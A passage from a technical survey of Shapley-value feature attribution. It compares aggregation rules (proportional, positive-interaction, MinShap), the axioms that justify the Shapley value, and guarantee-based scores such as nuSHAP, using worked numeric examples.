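To prove efficiency, we apply the recursive definition to the full coalition, which shows that all dividends, including Δ(∅) = v(∅), add up to v(all). The dividends of the non-empty coalitions therefore add up to v(all) − v(∅). Since the rule distributes each of these dividends completely, the features' shares have the same sum.

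The Shapley value divides every dividend equally, so λ_i(S) = 1/|S|. The landlord gets 3 from each pair and −1 from the coalition of all three, for a total of 5. Each peasant gets 3 − 1 = 2. These are the same payments as before, calculated without any joining orders.

If feature 1 of the two-feature model gets a share λ of the pair's dividend, its attribution is 1.5 + 2.5λ in the marginal game and 4.5 − 1.5λ in the conditional game. A larger share therefore raises its attribution in the marginal game and lowers it in the conditional game. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits Guillermo Owen with noticing in 1968 that giving a player more weight can reduce their payoff. When features are redundant, an analyst who gives a feature more weight because they consider it important may lower its attribution.

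### How the two families are related

Every rule in the Weber set also belongs to the Harsanyi set, and Dehez gives a short proof of this. Several mathematicians independently studied the Harsanyi set from the 1970s on, and *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games* (Vasil'ev and van der Laan, 2001) connected it to the Weber set.

When feature i joins a coalition, its marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions made up of i and any subset of the features already present. A single joining order therefore gives each coalition's dividend entirely to the member that joins last. When we average over orders, the share λ_i(S) becomes the probability that i is the last member of S to join. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one over the members of S, so they are valid shares.

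The converse fails with three or more features. Suppose an analyst gives feature 1 the whole dividend of {1, 2} and of {1, 3}, but only a third of the dividend of {1, 2, 3}. If these shares came from joining orders, feature 1 would always arrive after features 2 and 3. It would then always be last of the three, so it would also receive the entire dividend of {1, 2, 3}.

Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev (2002), in *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set*, and later Derks, van der Laan and Vasilev (2006), in *Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors*, worked out which dividend shares do come from joining orders. The condition is that, for every coalition T and every member i,

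Σ_{S containing T} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · λ_i(S) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the probability that the features up to and including i are exactly those in T. For T = {1} in the example, it equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/3 = −2/3, which cannot be a probability.

These shares define a rule outside the Weber set. In the landlord's game, with the landlord as feature 1, they give the landlord 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 and each peasant −1. The payments add up to 9, as they must, but the landlord never adds more than 9 to any coalition, and the peasants get negative payments although they never reduce the crop. According to Dehez, the Weber set consists of exactly the rules in the Harsanyi set that never give negative payments in games where adding a player never lowers the value.

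If no coalition of two or more features has a negative dividend, both families produce the same range of attributions. But correlated features often create negative dividends in the conditional game, so an analyst who designs dividend shares for that game should check the condition above.

### Sharing in proportion to individual effects

Shapley himself allowed for players with unequal weights. In a weighted Shapley value, each feature has a fixed positive weight w_i, and its share of a coalition's dividend is w_i divided by the total weight of the coalition's members. The proportional Shapley value takes these weights from the game, using the size of each feature's individual value:

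λ_i(S) = |v(i)| / Σ_{j in S} |v(j)|

This formula requires the empty coalition to have value 0. If it doesn't, one should subtract v(∅) first, because otherwise adding a constant to every prediction would change the shares. In the marginal game, the individual effects are then 1.5 and 0.5, so feature 1 gets three quarters of the pair's dividend. The attribution of feature 1 is 1.5 + 0.75 · 2.5 = 3.375, and that of feature 2 is 1.125.

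The conditional game gives the same two numbers under the proportional rule. Its individual effects of 4.5 and 1.5 also have a ratio of 3 to 1, and with two features the rule divides the total of 4.5 in that ratio. The match is a coincidence of the input (2, 1), but it shows that a rule can give the same result for different value functions. The Shapley values of the two games, however, differ by 1 for each feature.

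The proportional rule is not linear, but for any one game it is a weighted Shapley value, so it corresponds to a distribution over joining orders. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the rule from a sample of orders. They build each order backwards, drawing the last feature with probability proportional to its individual value, then the second-to-last from the remaining features in the same way, and so on. For two features, the probability that feature 1 comes last is its individual value divided by the sum of both individual values. The closed formula in their appendix inverts this ratio, so implementations should follow the sampling steps instead.

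One approach aims to explain how uncertain a prediction is. It builds prediction intervals, which contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, and divides the width or an endpoint of the interval among the features. It computes both the Shapley and the proportional values, and agreement between the two rankings is taken as a sign that the result does not depend on the aggregation rule.

Proportional sharing makes sense if features with larger individual effects should also get more credit for their joint effect. This is hard to defend when the features affect the output only through their interaction. In the model x1·x2 with a zero baseline, both individual values are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. If just one feature had a tiny effect of its own, it would get all the credit for the product. A related rule, proportional marginal effects, applies proportional sharing to the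 dual game to give no credit to features the model does not use.

### Ignoring negative interactions

Some non-linear rules give up efficiency on purpose. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, object that the Shapley value can give little credit to a feature that is powerful but replaceable. They use a model with eight yes-or-no features:

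f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8)

When all features are present, feature 4 determines the first maximum, which is 4, and feature 8 determines the second, which is 7. But the Shapley value of feature 8 is only 2.5, while that of feature 4 is 3.25. Feature 8 adds 7 if it arrives before features 5, 6 and 7, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Otherwise it adds only 1, because one of those three has already raised the maximum to 6.

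Chang and colleagues first rewrite the Shapley value as a feature's include-one score plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each other feature. An interaction is the change in one feature's marginal contribution when another feature joins the coalition:

I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Aggregated Positive Interactions keeps the Shapley value's weights but replaces every negative interaction with zero, so the two rules give the same scores when a game has no negative interactions. In the example with two maxima, Aggregated Positive Interactions gives feature 8 a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4.

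Whether this corrects an error depends on what the user wants to know. The rule finds features that could support the output by themselves, which is useful when several parts of an image each suffice to identify an object. But removing feature 8 lowers the output by only 1, which matters to a user who wants to know what the prediction depends on. The scores of all eight features also add up to 32, although the output is 11, so a user cannot read them as parts of the prediction.

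In the two-feature model, the rule gives 2.75 and 1.75 for the marginal game, where the interaction is positive. In the conditional game, it drops the negative interaction and gives 4.5 and 1.5, which are the include-one scores.

The rule also treats increases and decreases differently. If we explain −f instead of f, every linear rule reverses the signs of the attributions. Aggregated Positive Interactions gives 2.75 and 1.75 for f but −1.5 and −0.5 for −f, because the interaction in the marginal game is negative for −f. In a classifier with two classes, the explanation for one class would therefore not be the explanation for the other with the signs reversed. Chang and colleagues themselves advise caution with regression models, where a decrease in the output can be as meaningful as an increase.

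### Taking the smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average of a feature's marginal contributions with the minimum:

φ_i = min over all S without i of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

MinShap is a rule for selecting features, meant to test whether a feature still helps predict the outcome when all the others are available. The value of a coalition is how well the best model using only its features can predict the outcome, so a marginal contribution is never negative.

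The main example is a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with random noise of variance 1 added at each step. Alone, the three features explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance. Any coalition that includes X3 explains 3, so X1 and X2 are redundant once X3 is known. They still receive Shapley values of 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X3. The features' smallest contributions to any coalition are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly single out X3.

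In the two-feature model, we can value each coalition by the variance of the output it explains, which is 0 for the empty coalition, 2.75 for either feature alone and 4.25 for both together. Each feature adds 2.75 when it joins first and 1.5 when it joins second. The minimum contribution is 1.5 for both features, so neither is redundant.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero, provided that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. This condition, which they call null monotonicity, fails when features are informative only in combination. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, neither coin alone helps predict it. Both coins therefore have a minimum of zero and MinShap discards them, although together they determine the outcome. MinShap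 and leave-one-out also both give zero to two exact copies of a feature, because each copy is redundant given the other. A user who removes both then loses the information they carry.

If MinShap and leave-one-out agree in theory, any advantage of MinShap must come from how the two methods behave with limited data. Leave-one-out relies on one comparison between two estimated models. MinShap samples several joining orders and keeps a feature only if its smallest estimated contribution is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

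In four simulated settings with 20 features and 3,000 records each, MinShap selected the relevant features more accurately than the retraining method LOCO. Its selections were also more consistent across repeated simulations, with an average overlap of 78% to 98%, versus 67% to 74% for LOCO. When Zheng and Raskutti repeated LOCO on many subsamples and kept the features selected most often, it performed about as well as MinShap in three of the four settings but took much longer.

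A small sample of orders may not include one in which a redundant feature arrives after the features that make it redundant, but a larger sample gives a relevant feature more chances to get a low estimate by accident. Zheng and Raskutti therefore offer a less strict test that requires evidence from only some of the orders.

They also suggest applying MinShap to internal parts of a neural network, such as the attention heads that pass information between words, with the network's average output as the value. A part can lower this output when it joins a coalition, so its smallest contribution may be negative even if its leave-one-out score is zero. A minimum of zero therefore no longer identifies the redundant parts.

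## What do the Shapley axioms justify?

Researchers usually justify choosing the Shapley value over other aggregation rules with a uniqueness theorem. The theorem lists properties, called axioms, that a rule must have in every game, and it proves that only the Shapley value has them all:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition without them get the same attribution.
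- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two games.

According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's list had only three axioms, because his version of efficiency also covered dummy players. Under that version, if the members of a group determine the value of every coalition, they must together receive exactly the group's value. Adding a dummy player to the group does not change its value, so the dummy player must get 0.

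### Why only one rule remains

The marginal game of the two-feature model has the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 5. We can write it as the sum of four simpler games, one for each Harsanyi dividend:

| Game | No features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
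| Feature 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

The axioms determine every attribution in the table. In the constant game, both features are dummies and get 0. In the next two games, one feature is a dummy, so by efficiency the other gets the whole amount. In the pair game, the features are symmetric, so each gets half of the 2.5. By additivity, the attributions in the original game are the sums across these games, 2.75 and 1.75.

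The same argument works for any number of features. Every game is a sum of simple games, one for each coalition T. In the game for T, a coalition has the value Δ(T) if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Each member of T gets Δ(T)/|T|, and features outside T get 0. Adding a feature's amounts across all the simple games gives its Shapley value.

Each axiom is necessary, because dropping any one of them lets in other rules:

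| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed joining order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares for all features | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proportional Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of axioms in the SHAP paper. Besides efficiency, they required that missing features get 0 and that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises. They stated that these conditions made symmetry unnecessary. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, by Sundararajan and Najmi, gives a counterexample with the model x1·x2·x3. A rule that always uses the joining order 1, 2, 3 meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives almost all the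 credit to feature 3. Every other rule in the Weber set also meets them, so SHAP's theorem needs symmetry.

### Whether additivity belongs in machine learning

Bokati, Kosheleva and colleagues (2022), in *Why Shapley Value and Its Variants Are Useful in Machine Learning*, argue that the additivity axiom is natural for cooperative games but not for machine learning, and they derive the Shapley value without it. In economics, two games might represent two businesses with the same partners, and each partner's total income is the sum of what they earn from both.

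Additivity is still useful for some models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so an analyst can explain each tree separately and average the attributions. This works for the baseline, marginal and conditional value functions, because the forest's value under each of them is the average of the trees' values. It does not work for explaining squared error, because averaging the trees' squared errors does not give the forest's squared error.

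Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the uniqueness argument needs the axioms to hold only for games derived from the one being explained. These are its subgames, in which only some players can join, and everything that results from adding and subtracting them. This weakens another objection, that an analyst explains one game and has no reason to care how the rule treats all others. In the two-feature example, we can subtract the constant 0.5 from the full game and then subtract the subgames for feature 1 and feature 2, which leaves the pair game.

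### Axioms about games and axioms about models

None of the four axioms refers to a model, an input or a dataset. If an analyst filled in the coalition values with random numbers, the Shapley value would still be the only rule that satisfies the axioms. This uniqueness result is therefore a reason to use the Shapley value once a game exists, but it doesn't help an analyst choose the game.

This is easy to overlook because each axiom also has a version that refers to the model:

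| Axiom | In the game | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Attributions add up to v(all) − v(none) | Attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference input |
| Symmetry | Features that make equal contributions get equal attributions | Features that the model treats identically get equal attributions if their actual values are equal and their reference values are equal |
| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0 | A feature that the model ignores gets 0 |
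| Additivity | Attributions for a sum of games are sums | Attributions for a sum of models are sums |

The conditional attributions for f(x) = x1 satisfy the dummy axiom for the game but not for the model, because feature 2 gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

The two versions of symmetry can differ even when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two features, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose feature 1 equals 2 in 10% of cases and feature 2 equals 2 in 60% of cases. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions give the same result at the input (2, 2): feature 1 gets 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 and feature 2 gets 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The model treats the features identically, but feature 1 gets more because a value of 2 is rarer for it.

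In the conditional game, a feature is a dummy if learning its value never changes the expected output, whichever other features someone already knows. This is a clear statement about information, although it does not describe the model's computation. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they conclude that the axioms have a natural meaning for the model but none for the conditional game.

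They also report that conditional attributions are not additive over models, but their example changes the set of players. It explains the models y² and x at the input (5, 5), which almost never occurs in the data. The game for the first model includes only y, which gets 22.5, and the game for the second includes only x, so y gets 0. The game for the sum of the models includes both features, and y gets 13.25. If both features are players in every game, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25. The conditional value function is therefore additive over models as long as the players stay the same. An analyst who explains each tree in a forest using only the features in that tree would break this condition.

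A method can also lose the guarantees by splitting one game into several. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product x1·x2·x3, with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. If a network first computes x1·x2 and then multiplies by x3, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network starts with x2·x3, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The attributions depend on the order of multiplication even though the function is the same.

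### A uniqueness result for the baseline version

To determine the value function and the aggregation rule together, Sundararajan and Najmi state their axioms for the model. They consider methods that take a model, an input and a reference input. Besides the four model axioms in the table, with additivity extended to weighted sums of models, they require:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point does not change the attributions, provided the analyst converts the model and the reference as well. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius should make no difference.
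- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature's actual value never lowers its attribution.

They prove that only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies all six axioms, apart from some technical conditions.

The proof turns the explanation into a cost-sharing problem. Scale invariance allows us to shift and flip the features so that every reference value is 0 and no actual value is negative. We can then add a steep linear function to the model so that its output never falls when any feature rises. Linearity means that the original attributions equal the new model's attributions minus the linear function's. Both the new model and the linear function can be treated as the total cost of a service, where each feature's value is the amount one customer demands and its attribution is that customer's share of the cost. Friedman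 and Moulin proved in 1999 that only one method satisfies the axioms for such problems.

The conditional value function fails demand monotonicity as well as the dummy axiom for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100·x1 + x2 and a dataset in which the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional attribution of x2 from about 16.1 to about −7.9. The attribution falls because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1 and is therefore evidence of a high output.

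Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem omits efficiency from its final statement, although the cost-sharing result it relies on includes it. Without efficiency, a method that doubles every baseline Shapley value would also satisfy the stated axioms. The proof also requires the model to have bounded slopes. A decision tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so the published proof does not cover tree ensembles, even though baseline Shapley values are easy to define for them.

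The theorem also assumes that the explanation compares the input with one reference, and it does not determine which one. The marginal value function, which averages over many references, still satisfies the model's dummy axiom, linearity and demand monotonicity. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer one reference to many.

Finally, replacing one axiom can lead to a different method. Integrated Gradients becomes the unique method if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The baseline Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Both methods have a uniqueness theorem, so an analyst still has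 to decide which axiom matters more.

### Whether efficiency is enough

Il Idrissi and colleagues keep only one of Shapley's axioms, efficiency. They argue that SHAP appeals to users mainly because its attributions divide up the prediction, and less because of how it averages contributions. In the marginal game, the attributions 2.75 and 1.75 add up to the difference between the prediction of 5 and the average prediction of 0.5, so a user can read each attribution as part of that difference.

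But efficiency fixes only the sum. Attributions of 100 for feature 1 and −95.5 for feature 2 would also be efficient in this game. An analyst can make most other scores efficient by rescaling them. For example, the leave-one-out scores of 4 and 3 add up to 7, so multiplying both by 4.5/7 gives about 2.57 and 1.93, which add up to 4.5. However, the rescaled scores no longer show the effect of removing one feature.

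In practice, Il Idrissi and colleagues rely on more than efficiency. They recommend the Weber and Harsanyi sets, which exclude many strange rules. Every rule in those sets also satisfies the dummy axiom for games, because a dummy feature has no marginal contributions and belongs to no coalition with a non-zero dividend. Il Idrissi and colleagues also praise proportional marginal effects for giving no credit to features that the model ignores.

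The efficiency axiom is unnecessary for some questions. An engineer who wants to know how a prediction would change if one sensor failed needs that sensor's leave-one-out score, with a value function that describes the failure. The scores for different sensors describe separate failures, so they need not add up to the prediction.

The Banzhaf value has a different useful property, called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. In Shapley's example, the two peasants have Banzhaf values of 2.25 each. If they can join only as a pair, the pair and the landlord produce 9 together and nothing separately, so the pair's Banzhaf value is 4.5, the same as the peasants' combined value before merging. The peasants' Shapley values are 2 each, but the pair's Shapley value is also 4.5, so they gain 0.5 by merging.

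An analyst may not want the total credit to depend on whether two columns of a dataset count as one feature or two, since that is often a matter of formatting. However, the guarantee covers only a single merger of two players. If all three players merge, they get 9, while their original Banzhaf values add up to 9.75.

Covert and colleagues accept that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use, but they defend the full set of Shapley axioms. They consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because, unlike the Banzhaf value, it divides the total, and because it reflects interactions that a single marginal contribution can miss. They acknowledge that in one user study, people were less likely to understand SHAP's charts than simpler explanations.

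Averaging over many coalitions is a strong argument for using the Shapley value instead of a single marginal contribution when features interact. The argument is weaker against other rules in the Weber set, which can also average over many coalitions. These rules satisfy efficiency, dummy and additivity, so only symmetry excludes them. Symmetry is reasonable for an analyst who has no reason to treat two features differently, but knowing that one feature causes the other may be such a reason.

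### What a score of zero means

Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0, but a feature can also get 0 because its contributions cancel out, as feature 1's do in Hiabu and colleagues' example.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use the term "null importance" for a precise statement of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish several kinds. A feature may have no effect on the model's output, carry no information about the outcome, fail to improve predictions or have no causal effect. The value function determines which kind of irrelevance a Shapley value can reveal:

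| Value function | What it means if a feature adds nothing to any coalition |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Switching the feature between its actual and reference values never changes the output |
| Conditional | Learning the feature's value never changes the expected output |
| Causal | Setting the feature to its actual value never changes the expected output, even through other features that it influences |
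| Prediction loss | Including the feature never makes predictions more accurate |

A feature that adds nothing may still matter to the model. Under a fixed baseline, a feature whose actual value equals its reference value always gets an attribution of 0, even if the model relies on it heavily.

The causal value function averages the model's output after an intervention has set the present features to their actual values. Raskutti and colleagues state that a feature gets a causal Shapley value of 0 if setting it to different values never changes the expected output. Their proof needs a stronger condition, which they describe in words, that the feature also has no effect no matter which other features an intervention has already set. For example, in the model x1·x2 with independent features that average 0, the expected output stays at 0 whatever value x1 alone is set to. But at the input (2,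 1), the product is 2 and each feature gets a causal Shapley value of 1.

Contributions cannot cancel out if the value function measures how well the best possible model predicts from each coalition, because no contribution is then negative. A Shapley value of 0 therefore means that the feature adds nothing to any coalition. But a positive value does not mean that the model needs the feature when all the others are available. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain of three features, for example, the first feature gets a positive Shapley value although it is redundant once the third is known.

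Raskutti and colleagues simulated two such chains and compared SAGE with methods such as correlation, Lasso and LOCO. SAGE was the least successful at giving the earlier features in each chain zero credit. Crediting those features is an error if the user wants to know which features are necessary for prediction when all are available, but not if the user wants to know which ones influence the outcome, because changing the first feature in a chain changes everything after it.

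The same distinction matters for fairness audits. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected characteristic such as sex. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same under an intervention on the characteristic. A Shapley value of 0 for the characteristic in one applicant's prediction cannot establish either, because both standards concern the whole population and a value of 0 can result from contributions that cancel out.

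## Can an aggregation rule repair a badly chosen value function?

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that an aggregation rule cannot repair a badly chosen value function, because the rule only summarises the values it receives. This is true when those values do not depend on what the user wants to know. In other cases, the values contain that information but the Shapley value loses it, so a different rule can help.

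### Different models with the same game

Suppose two features always have the same value and average 0. Compare the models f(x) = x1 and f(x) = x2 at the input (2, 2):

| Model | Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | Conditional | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 | Marginal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | Marginal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each feature determines the other, so the two models have the same conditional game, and every rule gives them the same attributions. For example, a rule that always lets feature 1 join first attributes 2 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, which is right for the first model, which uses feature 1, but wrong for the second. The marginal games differ, so a rule applied to them can distinguish the models.

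Exact copies are rare, but the problem also occurs with moderate correlation. At the input (2, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional game of the two-feature model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has the values 0.5, 5, 2 and 5. Now consider a model that ignores feature 2:

g(x) = 1 + 3·x1 − x1²/2

The second model's average output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its output at x1 = 2 is 1 + 6 − 2 = 5. Given x2 = 1, the average of x1 is 0.5 and the average of x1² is 1, so the expected output is 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. The two models therefore have the same conditional game at this input, and feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.75 in both. Because the game's four values are the same for both models, no aggregation rule can use them to determine whether the model uses feature 2. In the marginal game, feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1.75 in the first model and 0 in the second.

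The marginal value function discards information about how the features are correlated. For f(x) = x1 at the input (2, 1), its values are 0, 2, 0 and 2 whatever the correlation. An analyst therefore cannot learn from this game whether x2 helps to predict the output, whichever aggregation rule they apply.

### A feature that fixes the output but scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, also blame the value function for misleading explanations. Their main example is a regression tree with two yes-or-no features:

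| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They explain the output at (1, 1), which feature 1 alone determines because the tree returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. They assume that all four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional games are the same. The values are 3/4 for no features, 1 for feature 1 alone, 5/4 for feature 2 alone, and 1 for both.

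Feature 1 adds 1/4 when it joins the empty coalition and subtracts 1/4 when it joins feature 2, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 when it joins the empty coalition and nothing when it joins feature 1, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Feature 2 therefore gets all the credit, even though feature 1 determines the output.

A fixed baseline can produce the same result. Létoffé and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if x1 = 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the game at (1, 1) assigns 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {x1}, 2 to {x2} and 1 to {x1, x2}, so the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds a continuous model with the same pattern, so the sudden jumps of a decision tree are not the cause.

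Two of these researchers, Huang and Marques-Silva, had earlier blamed the Shapley value itself. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they searched Boolean functions of three and four features for cases where the scores mislead. One of their examples returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0 because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and changing x3 makes no difference. Feature 3 still gets a Shapley value of 1/8, because x3 would affect the output if x1 were 0.

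### A game based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley value and changing the value function. A coalition has the value 1 if every input that matches the input being explained on the coalition's features gets the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. For a regression model, the analyst can count two outputs as the same if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In the regression tree, feature 1 guarantees the output and feature 2 does not. A set of features therefore has the value 1 if it contains feature 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 a Shapley value of 0. Political scientists have used the same construction since the 1950s to measure voting power. In their case, a coalition has the value 1 if it has enough votes to win, and a voter's score is the share of joining orders in which the voter turns a losing coalition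 into a winning one.

The new scores agree with a definition of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains no smaller set that does. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The proof has three steps:

- Adding a feature to a coalition never destroys a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel out.
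- If a feature belongs to an abductive explanation, the other members do not guarantee the prediction without it. The feature therefore contributes 1 when it joins them.
- If a feature contributes 1 to some coalition, the enlarged coalition contains an abductive explanation. The feature must belong to it, because otherwise the coalition would have guaranteed the prediction already.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a less drastic change, in which a coalition's value is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. In the regression tree, this gives coalition values of 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, and Shapley values of 1/2 and 0. They tested it on six small decision trees that earlier work had used to expose the problem. Over the 112 possible inputs, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But when a yes-or-no classifier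 predicts 1, the share of matching inputs with the same prediction is their average output. Known failures, such as the 1/8 for an irrelevant feature, therefore remain, apart from a possible change of sign.

Guarantee-based scores are also harder to compute. Fast algorithms can calculate ordinary Shapley values exactly for a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating guarantee-based scores for this class is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm probably does not exist.

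### How the new scores compare with SHAP

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the guarantee-based scores. It draws random orders for features to join the coalition and records which feature completes a guarantee in each. Checking every possible input would take too long, so nuSHAP counts a coalition as a guarantee if all sampled inputs that match it get the same prediction.

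The researchers compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using 50 inputs from each and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both tools used the same samples. The researchers ranked the features by each tool's scores and used rank-biased overlap to measure how closely the top five agreed. This measure takes the share of features that the two rankings have in common in the top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

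The next table shows the mean overlap. The comparison with the absolute values of the SHAP scores is fairer because nuSHAP scores are never negative. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random rankings, which is calculated from the weights and the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Overlap with SHAP | Overlap with absolute SHAP | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
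| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

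Marques-Silva and colleagues summarise these results as "essentially no correlation". That description fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but is too strong for the other datasets. The rankings agree closely on iris, and they overlap far more than expected by chance on spambase and dna.

The five weights add up to only 0.97, and the four that apply to iris add up to 0.94. These sums match the highest overlaps in their results for mux6 and iris, so the software probably does not rescale the total, and some rankings probably matched perfectly. This would explain why the overlap never reaches 1, which they also find surprising.

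The experiment measures how much the scores from the two games differ. It can't show which scores are right, because the researchers call a SHAP score misleading when it conflicts with logical relevance, and nuSHAP estimates scores designed to agree with logical relevance.

Relying on a sample is another weakness, because the sample may contain no input that would break a false guarantee. The researchers therefore describe their sample-based explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". If the sample is training data in which each feature value of the explained input occurs only once, each feature alone appears to guarantee the prediction. All features then get the same score, as they do with conditional averages over exact matches. SHAP's samples avoid this extreme because they mix values from the explained input with values from other records.

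### Whether a guarantee is what the user wants

Guarantee-based scores contain no information about the size or direction of a feature's effect. If the regression tree returned −1,000 for the input (0, 0) instead of −1/2, its scores would still be 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues want this property because the numbers that stand for classes such as "cat" and "dog" are arbitrary. Users of a model that predicts a price or a dose, however, often want to know the size of the effect.

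In the two-feature model at (2, 1), neither feature alone guarantees the output of 5, so each gets 1/2. The model 1,000·x1 + x2 also gives each feature 1/2, even though x1's coefficient is 1,000 times as large as x2's. A tolerance doesn't help, because a normally distributed feature is unbounded and can change the output by any amount.

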